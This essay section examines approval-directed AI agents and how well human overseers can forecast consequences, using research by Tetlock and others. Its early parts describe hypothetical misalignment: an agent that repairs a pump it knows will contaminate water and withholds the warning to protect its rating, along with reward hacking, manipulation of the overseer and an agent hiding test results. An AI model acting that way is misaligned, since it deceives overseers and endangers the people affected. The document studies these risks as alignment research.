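### Christiano's remedies for a weak overseer

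Shah was counting on an overseer more capable than the agent. Christiano had already suggested several ways to get one in the Arbital essay.

One option is to give Hugh far more time to think than would be practical if he really had to decide. This works only if Arthur can predict conclusions that Hugh has never reached. It also assumes that Hugh could work out the consequences from what he knows, but he can't discover a competitor's secret plans just by thinking longer. Christiano worried that very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities or convince him that he was living in a simulation. He preferred that Hugh spend a few hours at a desk under normal conditions.

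Hugh can also rate small steps inside Arthur's reasoning. In chess, he might judge which lines of play to explore and leave the final move to the search. Christiano thought that a system built from billions of such decisions, each considered in depth, could be much smarter than Hugh. This assumes that Hugh can recognize a good step without knowing where it leads, and that good steps add up to good decisions. Ngo thought it would be very hard to identify good steps without looking at their results. Christiano also wrote that such a system may make decisions "too subtle for Hugh to understand", which he considered an advantage. But this would make the agent less safe, because human understanding would no longer limit what it can do.

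Hugh could also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Assistants help if they know more than Hugh and tell him what he would want to know, and researchers can test this in trials. Farquhar and colleagues describe how a prediction market, where traders bet on the results of an action, could fail to reveal such information. In the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden hints about nationality would correctly predict a high reward and have no reason to mention the hints. The overseer would see the forecast of a high reward and approve. Hindsight makes approval depend on outcomes, which brings the risk of manipulation that Ngo described.

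Christiano's most ambitious remedy is to make the overseer and the agent more capable together. A simple Arthur advises Hugh on his ratings, then helps to oversee a better Arthur, and so on. Hugh needs to recognize which changes are improvements, but he doesn't need to judge the last agent in the series. In 2020 Shah pointed to two methods of this kind. In iterated amplification, a person works with copies of the current agent to train the next one. In debate, two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, so that each can expose the other's mistakes.

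A chain of overseers can also pass on errors. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher in the 2020 exchange, thought independent mistakes in such a system would be tolerable, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that influenced many later judgments.

### When only one of them foresees the harm

Christiano argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. His first example was an apathetic Hugh, whose careless ratings produce a careless Arthur, and he then extended the argument to other mistakes. If Arthur misunderstands Hugh, it will probably be inert rather than malicious. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, some of its intelligence is wasted, which people can fix by trial and error.

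This argument is convincing for mistakes that hurt an agent's performance in ways people soon notice. It is much less convincing for an action that looks excellent but does damage later, because people have nothing to correct until the damage appears. The result then depends on who foresees the harm. The table assumes that the overseer would rate the action highest if they were unaware of the harm.

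| Who foresees the harm | An agent that cares only about the rating | If the rating also draws on what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Avoids the action | No change |
| Only the overseer | Avoids it if it can predict the low rating | Little change, since the agent has nothing to add |
| Only the agent | Takes the action | The overseer learns of the harm and the agent avoids the action |
| Neither | Takes the action | No change |

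Approval direction works well when only the overseer foresees the harm. Arthur can learn that Hugh dislikes a type of action without knowing why. Christiano thought even a fairly weak reasoner could learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. If Arthur is unsure, it can ask Hugh, provided Hugh rates asking highly.

The case where only the agent foresees the harm is worse. Suppose Arthur manages a town's water supply and can either repair an old pump or replace it. Hugh would rate the repair at 0.9 and the replacement at 0.7. Arthur has worked out that the repair will contaminate the water within a year, but Hugh would not realize this even after hours of thought. Arthur therefore still expects Hugh to rate the repair at 0.9, so it repairs the pump despite expecting the contamination.

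Arthur has no reason to mention the contamination either, since a warning might reduce the rating to 0.1. Hugh could disapprove whenever Arthur withholds a forecast, but he would have to know that Arthur had made one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an agent could explain its action before the overseer rates it, but acknowledge that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Christiano wanted Hugh to understand what Arthur was thinking and why, so that Hugh would see the forecast itself and not only Arthur's account of it.

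If Hugh understood the current situation, he would know about a corroded valve, for example, but not about any consequence he failed to infer from it.

Christiano acknowledged in the Arbital essay that an agent maximizing Hugh's approval might find and take actions that Hugh wrongly rates highly. He hoped to prevent this by making Arthur's reasoning approval-directed too, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for his own mistakes. But in the pump example, Arthur didn't search for Hugh's mistakes. For the safeguard to work there, Hugh would have to notice the point where Arthur disregarded the contamination and disapprove of it.

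A goal-directed agent that valued clean water would have replaced the pump. One whose goal left out water quality would have made the same repair as Arthur, and might have hidden the test results to keep anyone from interfering.

### The learned stand-in for the overseer

The pump example assumes that Arthur predicts Hugh perfectly. A real agent would have to rely on a learned model of its overseer, which can introduce its own errors.

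Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, discussed this as part of wireheading, in which an agent takes control of the signal that measures its success. An agent that maximizes the reward it expects to receive has an incentive to do so. One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current measure. A plan to change the measure then usually scores badly. But if the measure is how much a person likes the plan, the agent can still manipulate the person, which Demski called the hard problem of wireheading. Approval-directed agents avoid this because they don't plan for overall approval. That left the questions of how to trust the learned model of human judgment and how to compete with systems that plan ahead.

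Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, returned to both questions in March 2026. He explained that the idea is attractive because Hugh scores plans as he is now. A plan to brainwash Hugh would please the brainwashed Hugh, but the present Hugh gives it a low score.

However, no real person could do all the scoring. Byrnes noted that one human going about their day considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and estimated that useful AI would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The AI would also frame its plans in terms that people can't read. So a learned imitation of Hugh has to do the scoring, and it may differ from the real Hugh. The optimizer's curse then applies to the imitation's errors as well as to Hugh's own.

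Even a perfect imitation would share Hugh's ignorance. If an AI is trying to invent a new kind of nanotechnology, it may need to explore a physical effect that Hugh has never heard of. Hugh doesn't know whether that is worth doing, so his imitation doesn't either. An ordinary human supervisor outside the system would limit the agent less, because he can wait for results, while the imitation has to judge each idea as it comes up.

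Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification would solve these problems, and suggests a different approach based on human pride. Someone who admires an honest friend usually doesn't want to win the friend's respect through a trick, because they imagine the friend disapproving as soon as they think of it. The friend can influence a physicist this way without understanding any physics. An overseer might similarly instil honesty in an agent and leave the technical forecasts to it. The overseer's ignorance would then matter less, but the agent would again do much of the predicting. One reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is actually good. Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether the idea can lead to a safe design.

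### Move 37

The standard example of a good action that experts would have rejected is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant after the game. If AlphaGo had needed those players' approval for each move, it would have played something else. Farquhar and colleagues accept that finding such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent trained with MONA.

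They reply that Go is a special case because its reward, winning, is exactly what the designers want. In most other tasks the reward may be wrong, especially in unfamiliar situations. A strategy that nobody understands may then be a discovery or a bad strategy that gets too high a reward, and people can't always tell which. MONA keeps the agent from learning either kind.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how harmful the bad strategies are. If a bad strategy does 50 times as much harm as a good one does good, giving up both kinds is worthwhile when more than one strategy in 51 is bad. If it does only five times as much harm, the threshold is one in six. Nobody knows the real numbers. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from current systems were limited enough that developers didn't need MONA for them, except to protect safety properties so important that even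 rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The players watching the match also had much less help than Christiano would give Hugh. With several days and a strong Go program to explore possible replies, Hugh might well have approved of Move 37. But most of the foresight would then have come from the program, which had learned by winning and losing games. It could test its forecasts by playing out the position thousands of times, which an overseer can't do with a new law or a company merger.

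## How far ahead experts forecast world events

An overseer who rates a new law or a company merger must rely on a forecast. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has collected experts' forecasts of world events since the 1980s and compared them with what happened. His results, and those of later forecasting tournaments, show roughly how large people's errors are over different periods and whether they tend to run in one direction.

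### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade a forecast with the Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst gives a government a 90% chance of surviving the year. The analyst scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it survives and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it falls. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

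A single outcome can't show whether a 90% forecast was reasonable, since such forecasts should fail one time in ten. With many forecasts, researchers can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Philip Tetlock said in a Knowledge at Wharton interview (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that when political experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The average Brier score of such forecasts, where lower is better, is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for answering 50% every time. If the experts had said 70%, they would have scored 0.21.

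The difference of 0.04 comes from poor calibration. The other 0.21, called refinement, remains because the experts couldn't tell which events would be among the 30% that didn't happen. A forecaster lowers it by giving high probabilities to the events that happen and low ones to those that don't. Someone who always states the average frequency is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

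For an approval-directed agent, this ability to tell cases apart usually matters more than calibration, because only the ranking of the actions affects its choice. But calibration does matter when the overseer must weigh a small chance of disaster against a small but certain loss.

### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's first large project ran for almost 20 years, and he published the results in the book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. For most questions they divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). Participants answered questions about two countries in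 their own field and two outside it, so Tetlock could compare specialists with outsiders on the same questions. Short-term forecasts were for one or two years ahead, and long-term ones usually for three to five.

The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of always predicting more of the same. Formal statistical models did best. Gardner and Tetlock add that the experts fell into two overlapping groups. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea and often called outcomes certain or impossible, did worse than random guessing. "Foxes", who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more, beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rule. If an agent averaged both groups' ratings, the hedgehogs' more extreme ratings would have more influence on which action ranked first.

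*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts in Tetlock's project struggled to outperform specialists from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates (the usual frequency of an event) for changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators. The paper explicitly rejects the summary that experts are no better than chimpanzees, which is how many people remembered Gardner and Tetlock's description of the average expert as "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee". The British politician Michael Gove cited Tetlock's book during the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt experts. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading". He said that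 ignoring experts completely is dangerous, but didn't claim that they would be right about Brexit.

The experts' long-term forecasts were only slightly less accurate than their short-term ones, partly because the short-term forecasts were already poor. In the short term, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points, and their forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes. In the long term, the figures were about 16 points and 13%. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which looked up these scores, found a smaller decline than it had expected. The popular summary that expert accuracy falls to chance after five years overstates the decline, though Tetlock himself wrote in 2015 that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out".

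### The record beyond five years

Evidence about longer periods is scarce, even though people have published long-range predictions for decades. Open Philanthropy reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. Few forecasters gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, so a high score could just mean that the questions were easy.

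Even precise forecasts could be hard to score. A study commissioned by Open Philanthropy included a 1975 forecast of the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The study scored it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Approval ratings are at least as hard to check. An overseer who rates a proposal 0.8 hasn't named an event or a date, so nobody can work out later how much of a bad rating came from a bad forecast.

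Open Philanthropy also found some evidence in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's later entry in a tournament run by the US intelligence community. Most of its questions covered only the next one to six months. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary volunteers favoured the right answer about as often as they would have by chance. Superforecasters, the participants with the best records, did much better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125.

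### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer-range forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

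India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 border questions ended in a change, including Sudan's breakup and Russia's conflicts with Georgia and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicted no change. The other always used the actual frequency of change in that period as its forecast, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand. The table gives the average Brier scores.

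| Question and period | No change | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

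The simple rules are a fairer comparison for these scores than the 0.25 from always guessing 50%. All the scores are much better than 0.25, mainly because most of the events didn't happen.

On nuclear weapons, experts averaged 0.034 across the three periods and non-experts 0.057. Over 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts had given 52% and 13%. Experts were also wrong less often when they put the chance above 50%, at 23% of the time against 45% for non-experts.

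In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away from doing so. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that someone could reproduce most of this skill by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is threatened, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether pressure or aid could persuade it to stop.

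Expertise didn't help in forecasting border changes. Experts had an average error of 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance. Over 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, so they distinguished the two much less well than experts did on nuclear weapons. Error also grew about 2.5 times faster with each added year than it did on nuclear weapons. By 25 years, the border forecasters' error was 0.15, only slightly below the true-frequency rule's 0.17, while the nuclear experts had half the rule's error. Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes borders change.

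An overseer's foresight may therefore vary greatly between subjects, and qualifications don't reliably show where it is good. The border experts had written articles or other analyses on secession, civil war or boundary disputes, so a designer looking for an overseer would probably have chosen them.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its faults. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and at most 11 in either year counted as experts on a topic, based on how they described themselves. The researchers chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Much of the experts' lead depends on a few events, because only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and two of them counted in both years' forecasts. The experts still led when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, or as if an arms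 race had broken out in the Middle East.

Some of the other faults probably made the forecasters look worse. They spent about a minute on each country, far less than the few hours Christiano would give Hugh. They also had to answer in multiples of 10% and round anything below 5% to 0. As a result, 65% of all the judgments were 0.

A good forecasting record may not show who is right about catastrophes. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the experts would have scored worse over the 10- and 25-year forecasts together, with 0.85 against the others' 0.73 (lower is better). Nobody knows whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Choosing an overseer by past accuracy could therefore mean choosing someone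 who has dismissed the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

### How small risks add up

If an event has the same probability f every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% annual chance of nuclear war. Over a century this compounds to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Adding up the yearly figures gives 100%, which is too high, and averaging them gives 1% for the whole century, which is far too low.

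The forecasters in the 25-year study did neither of these exactly. Their estimates rose by an average of 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25. Compounding matched their answers better than adding did. But most of those who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too slowly, as if they were reluctant to move far from their first number. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula. Some forecasters may have expected the risk to fall over time, which would justify a slower rise, though Tetlock and colleagues doubt that this was true of the years after 1997.

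An overseer can make this mistake within a single rating if an action creates a lasting danger. Suppose an agent proposes to keep using an old chemical tank that has a 1% chance of leaking each year. Over 30 years the chance of a leak is 26%. An overseer who thinks of the tank as a 1% risk, or rounds that down to zero, will approve of keeping it.

Many separate actions with small risks need not cause this problem. If each rating includes the right deduction for that action's risk, the overseer doesn't need to work out the total risk. In Christiano's bridge example, if ratings reflect the stakes, an overseer who counts the 1% risk of collapse always rates waiting above crossing. If the overseer instead rounds the risk to zero, crossing is rated 1 instead of 0.99, and the agent drives across. Across 100 such bridges, the chance of at least one collapse is 63.4%, although each rating was off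 by only 0.01.

Software agents can take far more than a hundred actions. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident, 10,000 actions have a 63% chance of causing at least one. People can hardly perceive a 1 in 10,000 risk, let alone rate it on a ten-point scale.

Scoring overseers on past forecasts won't necessarily teach them to notice such risks, since the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0% from one of 1%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 1 and 0.98, and if it doesn't, they score 0 and 0.0001. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes. When an event happens, the penalty is −ln(f), where f is the forecast probability. This is 2.3 for a forecast of 10%, 4.6 for 1% and infinite for 0%.

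### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A larger and more recent test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They spent about four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

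Superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

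Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability they had given to what AI systems actually achieved on four tests.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

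On climate technology, both groups instead expected too much progress, and the specialists were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the typical specialist had expected $3.50 and the typical superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while specialists had expected 600,000 and superforecasters 320,000.

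These shared errors do the most damage under an approval-directed design. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but didn't beat the trend rule. A committee drawn from either group in 2022 would probably have approved a three-year plan that depended on AI staying bad at olympiad mathematics.

No single correction would fix all of these errors. In the 25-year study, forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by about 6 percentage points over the full period and underestimated border changes by about 3. In the tournament, forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in green technology. A designer who knew only that overseers tend to misjudge change wouldn't know whether to raise or lower their forecasts.

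The tournament's next group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%. The results so far don't show which group to believe about the longer term, because forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views of long-run risks.

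Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of recent AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasts made a year ahead for 2025 were, taken together, about right on test scores, but they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public.

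Collective forecasts look even better over a much wider range of topics. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, covering periods from hours to years. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forecasts can therefore be well calibrated overall and still have large errors on the questions an overseer most needs to get right.

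### Forecasting an event and rating an action

These scores measure how well people foresee what will happen, so they apply directly to actions whose success depends on events the overseer can't influence. If an agent proposes a pipeline across a disputed border, the overseer has to make the same kind of forecast as Tetlock's participants did, and will probably do about as well.

Most ratings also depend on the action's effects, which someone who forecasts events well can still misjudge. Suppose a town has a 30% chance of flooding, and a levee would cut it to 15%. One overseer thinks the chance is 60% but knows the levee would halve it. Another knows the chance is 30% but thinks the levee would do nothing. The second overseer's flood forecast is more accurate if there is no levee, but only the first will approve of building one.

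A thought experiment from Tetlock and colleagues shows that two forecasters can agree on the probability of an event but disagree about how a policy would affect it. In 1997, one forecaster gives North Korea's government a 20% chance of surviving for ten years, and a 90% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons if it survives. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of acquiring them if it does. Both arrive at an 18% chance of a nuclear North Korea, so they will receive the same score whatever happens. If an aid programme guaranteed the government's survival, the first would expect that chance to rise from 18% to 90%, and the second would expect it to rise only to 20%.

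AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists questions about how one event would affect the chance of another as a remaining challenge. Alexander's example is how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster who considers only how often the two occur together can easily get the answer wrong, because a weak economy might make both more likely without either causing the other.

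Forecasts of effects are also harder to score. If the town builds the levee and no flood comes, nobody can observe whether the town would have flooded without the levee. Researchers can get around this by running a randomized trial, where only some people receive a treatment, and asking forecasters to predict the difference in outcomes before the results come in.

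## How well people predict the effects of an action

The economist David Rhys Bernard used this approach on trials that ran for years. His request for money on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, was titled *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. In it, he called predictions of an action's effects "impact" forecasts and wrote that most forecasting research concerns "state" forecasts, which predict what the world will be like.

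### Effects that take years to appear

Bernard chose seven trials whose long-run results, from five to ten years after the start, would reach him in 2023. Only early results, typically from the second year, were available beforehand. Someone predicting a trial's tenth-year result was therefore predicting about eight years past the latest evidence, but Bernard could soon score the prediction.

Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger reported the results in *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024). Their 511 participants, a mix of experienced forecasters, academics and members of the public, made 25,980 forecasts of short-run and long-run effects. The experienced forecasters and the academics both did better than the public, but neither group consistently beat a set of simple benchmarks. Averaging people's forecasts improved accuracy. Bernard and Schoenegger also gave randomly chosen participants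 advice on forecasting, details of the programme or information about the place where it ran, but found no evidence that any of these made forecasts more accurate.

That result is discouraging for Christiano's hope of strengthening Hugh with more information. It isn't decisive, because Bernard expected all seven surveys to take about two hours in total, or 17 minutes per trial, whereas Hugh would spend a few hours on each action.

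Bernard explained on Manifund that the experienced forecasters did better than the academics on a logarithmic score, which uses all the probabilities a person gives to different results, but that their best guesses were not significantly closer to the truth. All three groups were overconfident, the forecasters least so. The forecasters' advantage was therefore in judging how wrong they might be. An agent that acts on a single rating gains nothing from this skill unless the overseer gives lower ratings to actions whose effects are uncertain.

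Bernard and Schoenegger concluded that long-run forecasting is extremely difficult. Seven trials are too few to establish how quickly accuracy generally falls over time, since one programme whose benefits unexpectedly faded could change the result.

Statistical predictions of long-run effects are easier to produce in large numbers. One method uses existing data to estimate how early outcomes, such as test scores, relate to later ones, such as income, and then predicts a programme's later effects from its early ones. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compared such predictions with the actual results of nine long-run trials in development economics. The predictions were too low on average, possibly because a programme can change people's later lives in ways that none of the early measurements capture. An overseer who judges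 a programme by its early results could also underestimate its later effects.

Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* gives a rough idea of how much weight such predictions deserve. As a prediction reaches further ahead it becomes noisier and needs more of the shrinking that Smith and Winkler proposed, here towards an effect of zero. In Bernard's preferred, best-case estimates, a predicted benefit keeps 10% of its face value after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. Both figures fit the formula

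1 / (1 + t/62),

where t is the number of years. By the same formula, a benefit predicted for ten years from now would keep 86% of its value. Bernard warns that these numbers are highly uncertain, and people's forecasts may well get worse faster than statistical ones.

Different groups can err in opposite directions. Katherine Casey and her colleagues collected forecasts of the long-run effects of an aid programme in Sierra Leone. According to the economist Nicholas Otis, Sierra Leoneans generally overestimated the effects, while academics in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, underestimated them. An agent might therefore run the programme if its overseers were the Sierra Leoneans and reject it if they were the academics.

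### Putting the options in order

For an approval-directed agent, the order of the ratings matters more than their accuracy as estimates. Researchers can compare the two in shorter trials, which are much more common.

In DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker had one of 18 incentives, which included payment per point, delayed payment and comparisons with other workers. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results for three of the incentives and asked them to predict the results for the other 15.

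A typical expert was off by about 170 points, on scores of around 2,000. The average of all the experts' forecasts was off by only about 95 points, and it was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Its largest error was for a tiny payment, which many experts expected to discourage workers. The average forecast for that incentive was about 12% too low.

The experts predicted the scores better than students and other non-experts, but they were no better at putting the incentives in order. Citations, academic rank and field made no difference to accuracy. The designers of a greedy agent that had to pick the best incentive would have gained little by using professors instead of students.

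The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. If the true values of the options and the errors in the ratings both follow bell curves, and the ratings are equally noisy, the correlation is also the share of the possible gain that a greedy agent gets. The possible gain is how much better it is to always take the best option than to choose at random. At 0.77, the agent would get about three quarters of that gain.

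Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested how well experts can rank policies by their effects. He used 9,295 forecasts by 863 academic experts about seven large randomized experiments in Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, on subjects from psychotherapy to COVID-19 vaccination. When comparing two policies, 65% of individual experts picked the one that turned out to have the larger effect. The average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time, and the average of ten was right about 83% of the time.

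Under the same bell-curve assumptions, someone who picks the better of two options with probability p collects this share of the possible gain:

sin(π(p − ½)).

An agent that relied on one of these experts, with 65% accuracy, would achieve 45% of the possible gain, while one that relied on 30 of them, with 86% accuracy, would achieve 90%.

Averaging worked nearly as well here as it would have if the experts' errors had been completely independent. In that case, groups of 30 would have picked the better policy about 89% of the time. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters of AI progress shared much more of their error. One likely reason for the difference is that an expert who is too hopeful about every policy can still rank them correctly.

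Even a large group gets some questions wrong. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to strangers and counted how many came back.

| Money in the wallet | Economists' prediction | Actual return rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 39% |
| $13 | 69% | 57% |
| $94 | 66% | 66% |

The economists predicted the return rate for the fullest wallets exactly, but they expected wallets with more money to be returned less often, when in fact they were returned more often. An agent that wanted its wallets returned and followed the economists' ratings would not have put the $94 in them.

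Picking the best option from a long list is harder than comparing two options. Milkman and colleagues tested 22 sets of text messages encouraging Walmart pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. The most effective set told people that a vaccine was waiting for them. Neither experts nor members of the public predicted that it would work best.

### Acting or leaving things alone

Forecasters are much less reliable at judging whether to intervene at all, because they tend to overestimate the effects of interventions. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) studied nudges, small changes such as a reworded letter that encourage people to do something without forcing them. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", covering 23 million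 people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the difference to the selective publication of striking results.

Most people who were asked to predict the results of the government trials overestimated the effects, but nudge unit staff came very close. The staff had probably seen many of their own letters achieve little, while academics knew the field mainly through published successes.

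Suppose an overseer expects one letter to bring in 9 more people per hundred and another to bring in 6, when the true figures are 1.5 and 1. An agent choosing between the two letters will correctly pick the first. But if sending a letter costs as much as 3 extra people are worth, the agent should send neither. As with the oil field, overestimating both options does harm only because the agent could also do nothing. For an AI agent, doing nothing or asking first is often the safe option.

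DellaVigna's later work with Eva Vivalt suggests that the overestimate is general. Their *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts collected by the Social Science Prediction Platform for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were more accurate than other people, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

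The gap in accuracy between experts and the public varies from study to study. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of policy-related experiments. The economists were consistently more accurate.

In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), Dillon Bowen compared predictions by 640 behavioural scientists with those of simple models, such as a rule that no nudge has any effect. The scientists' predictions, which included forecasts for the key-pressing task, the flu messages and the nudge units, were no better than the models' and often worse. Evans and colleagues also found, across 104 papers with more than 3,000 measured outcomes, that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than they differed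 from zero.

This matters less for a greedy agent, because a rule that predicts zero for everything can have a smaller average error than an expert but gives the agent no way to choose between two letters. Evans and colleagues found that some ways of combining forecasts picked the better policy more often than chance. A designer could use the experts' forecasts to rank the actions and a record of past trials to decide whether the top-ranked one is worth taking. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend a similar approach, shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records.

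Learning from results might remove the excess optimism over time, but people learn unevenly. Otis reports that Vivalt and Aidan Coville found that policymakers pay too little attention to how uncertain a result is. They also changed their minds more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. An overseer who learned this way could become more optimistic after a mixed set of results.

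### Which research ideas will work

Judging research plans in AI is a harder test, since a plan often involves something nobody has tried. Developers might also want to give this task to an approval-directed agent.

In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated research ideas written by a large language model as more novel than ideas by human researchers. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed up in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* by randomly assigning each of 43 researchers one idea, from either the model or a human. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

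Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The reviewers had therefore overrated the model's proposals by more than the human ones, and an AI agent choosing by the first ratings would have favoured AI-generated ideas over better human ones. The optimizer's curse does most damage when errors follow this pattern. The sample was small, though, and some of the drop in ratings may reflect how well each researcher carried out an unfamiliar idea.

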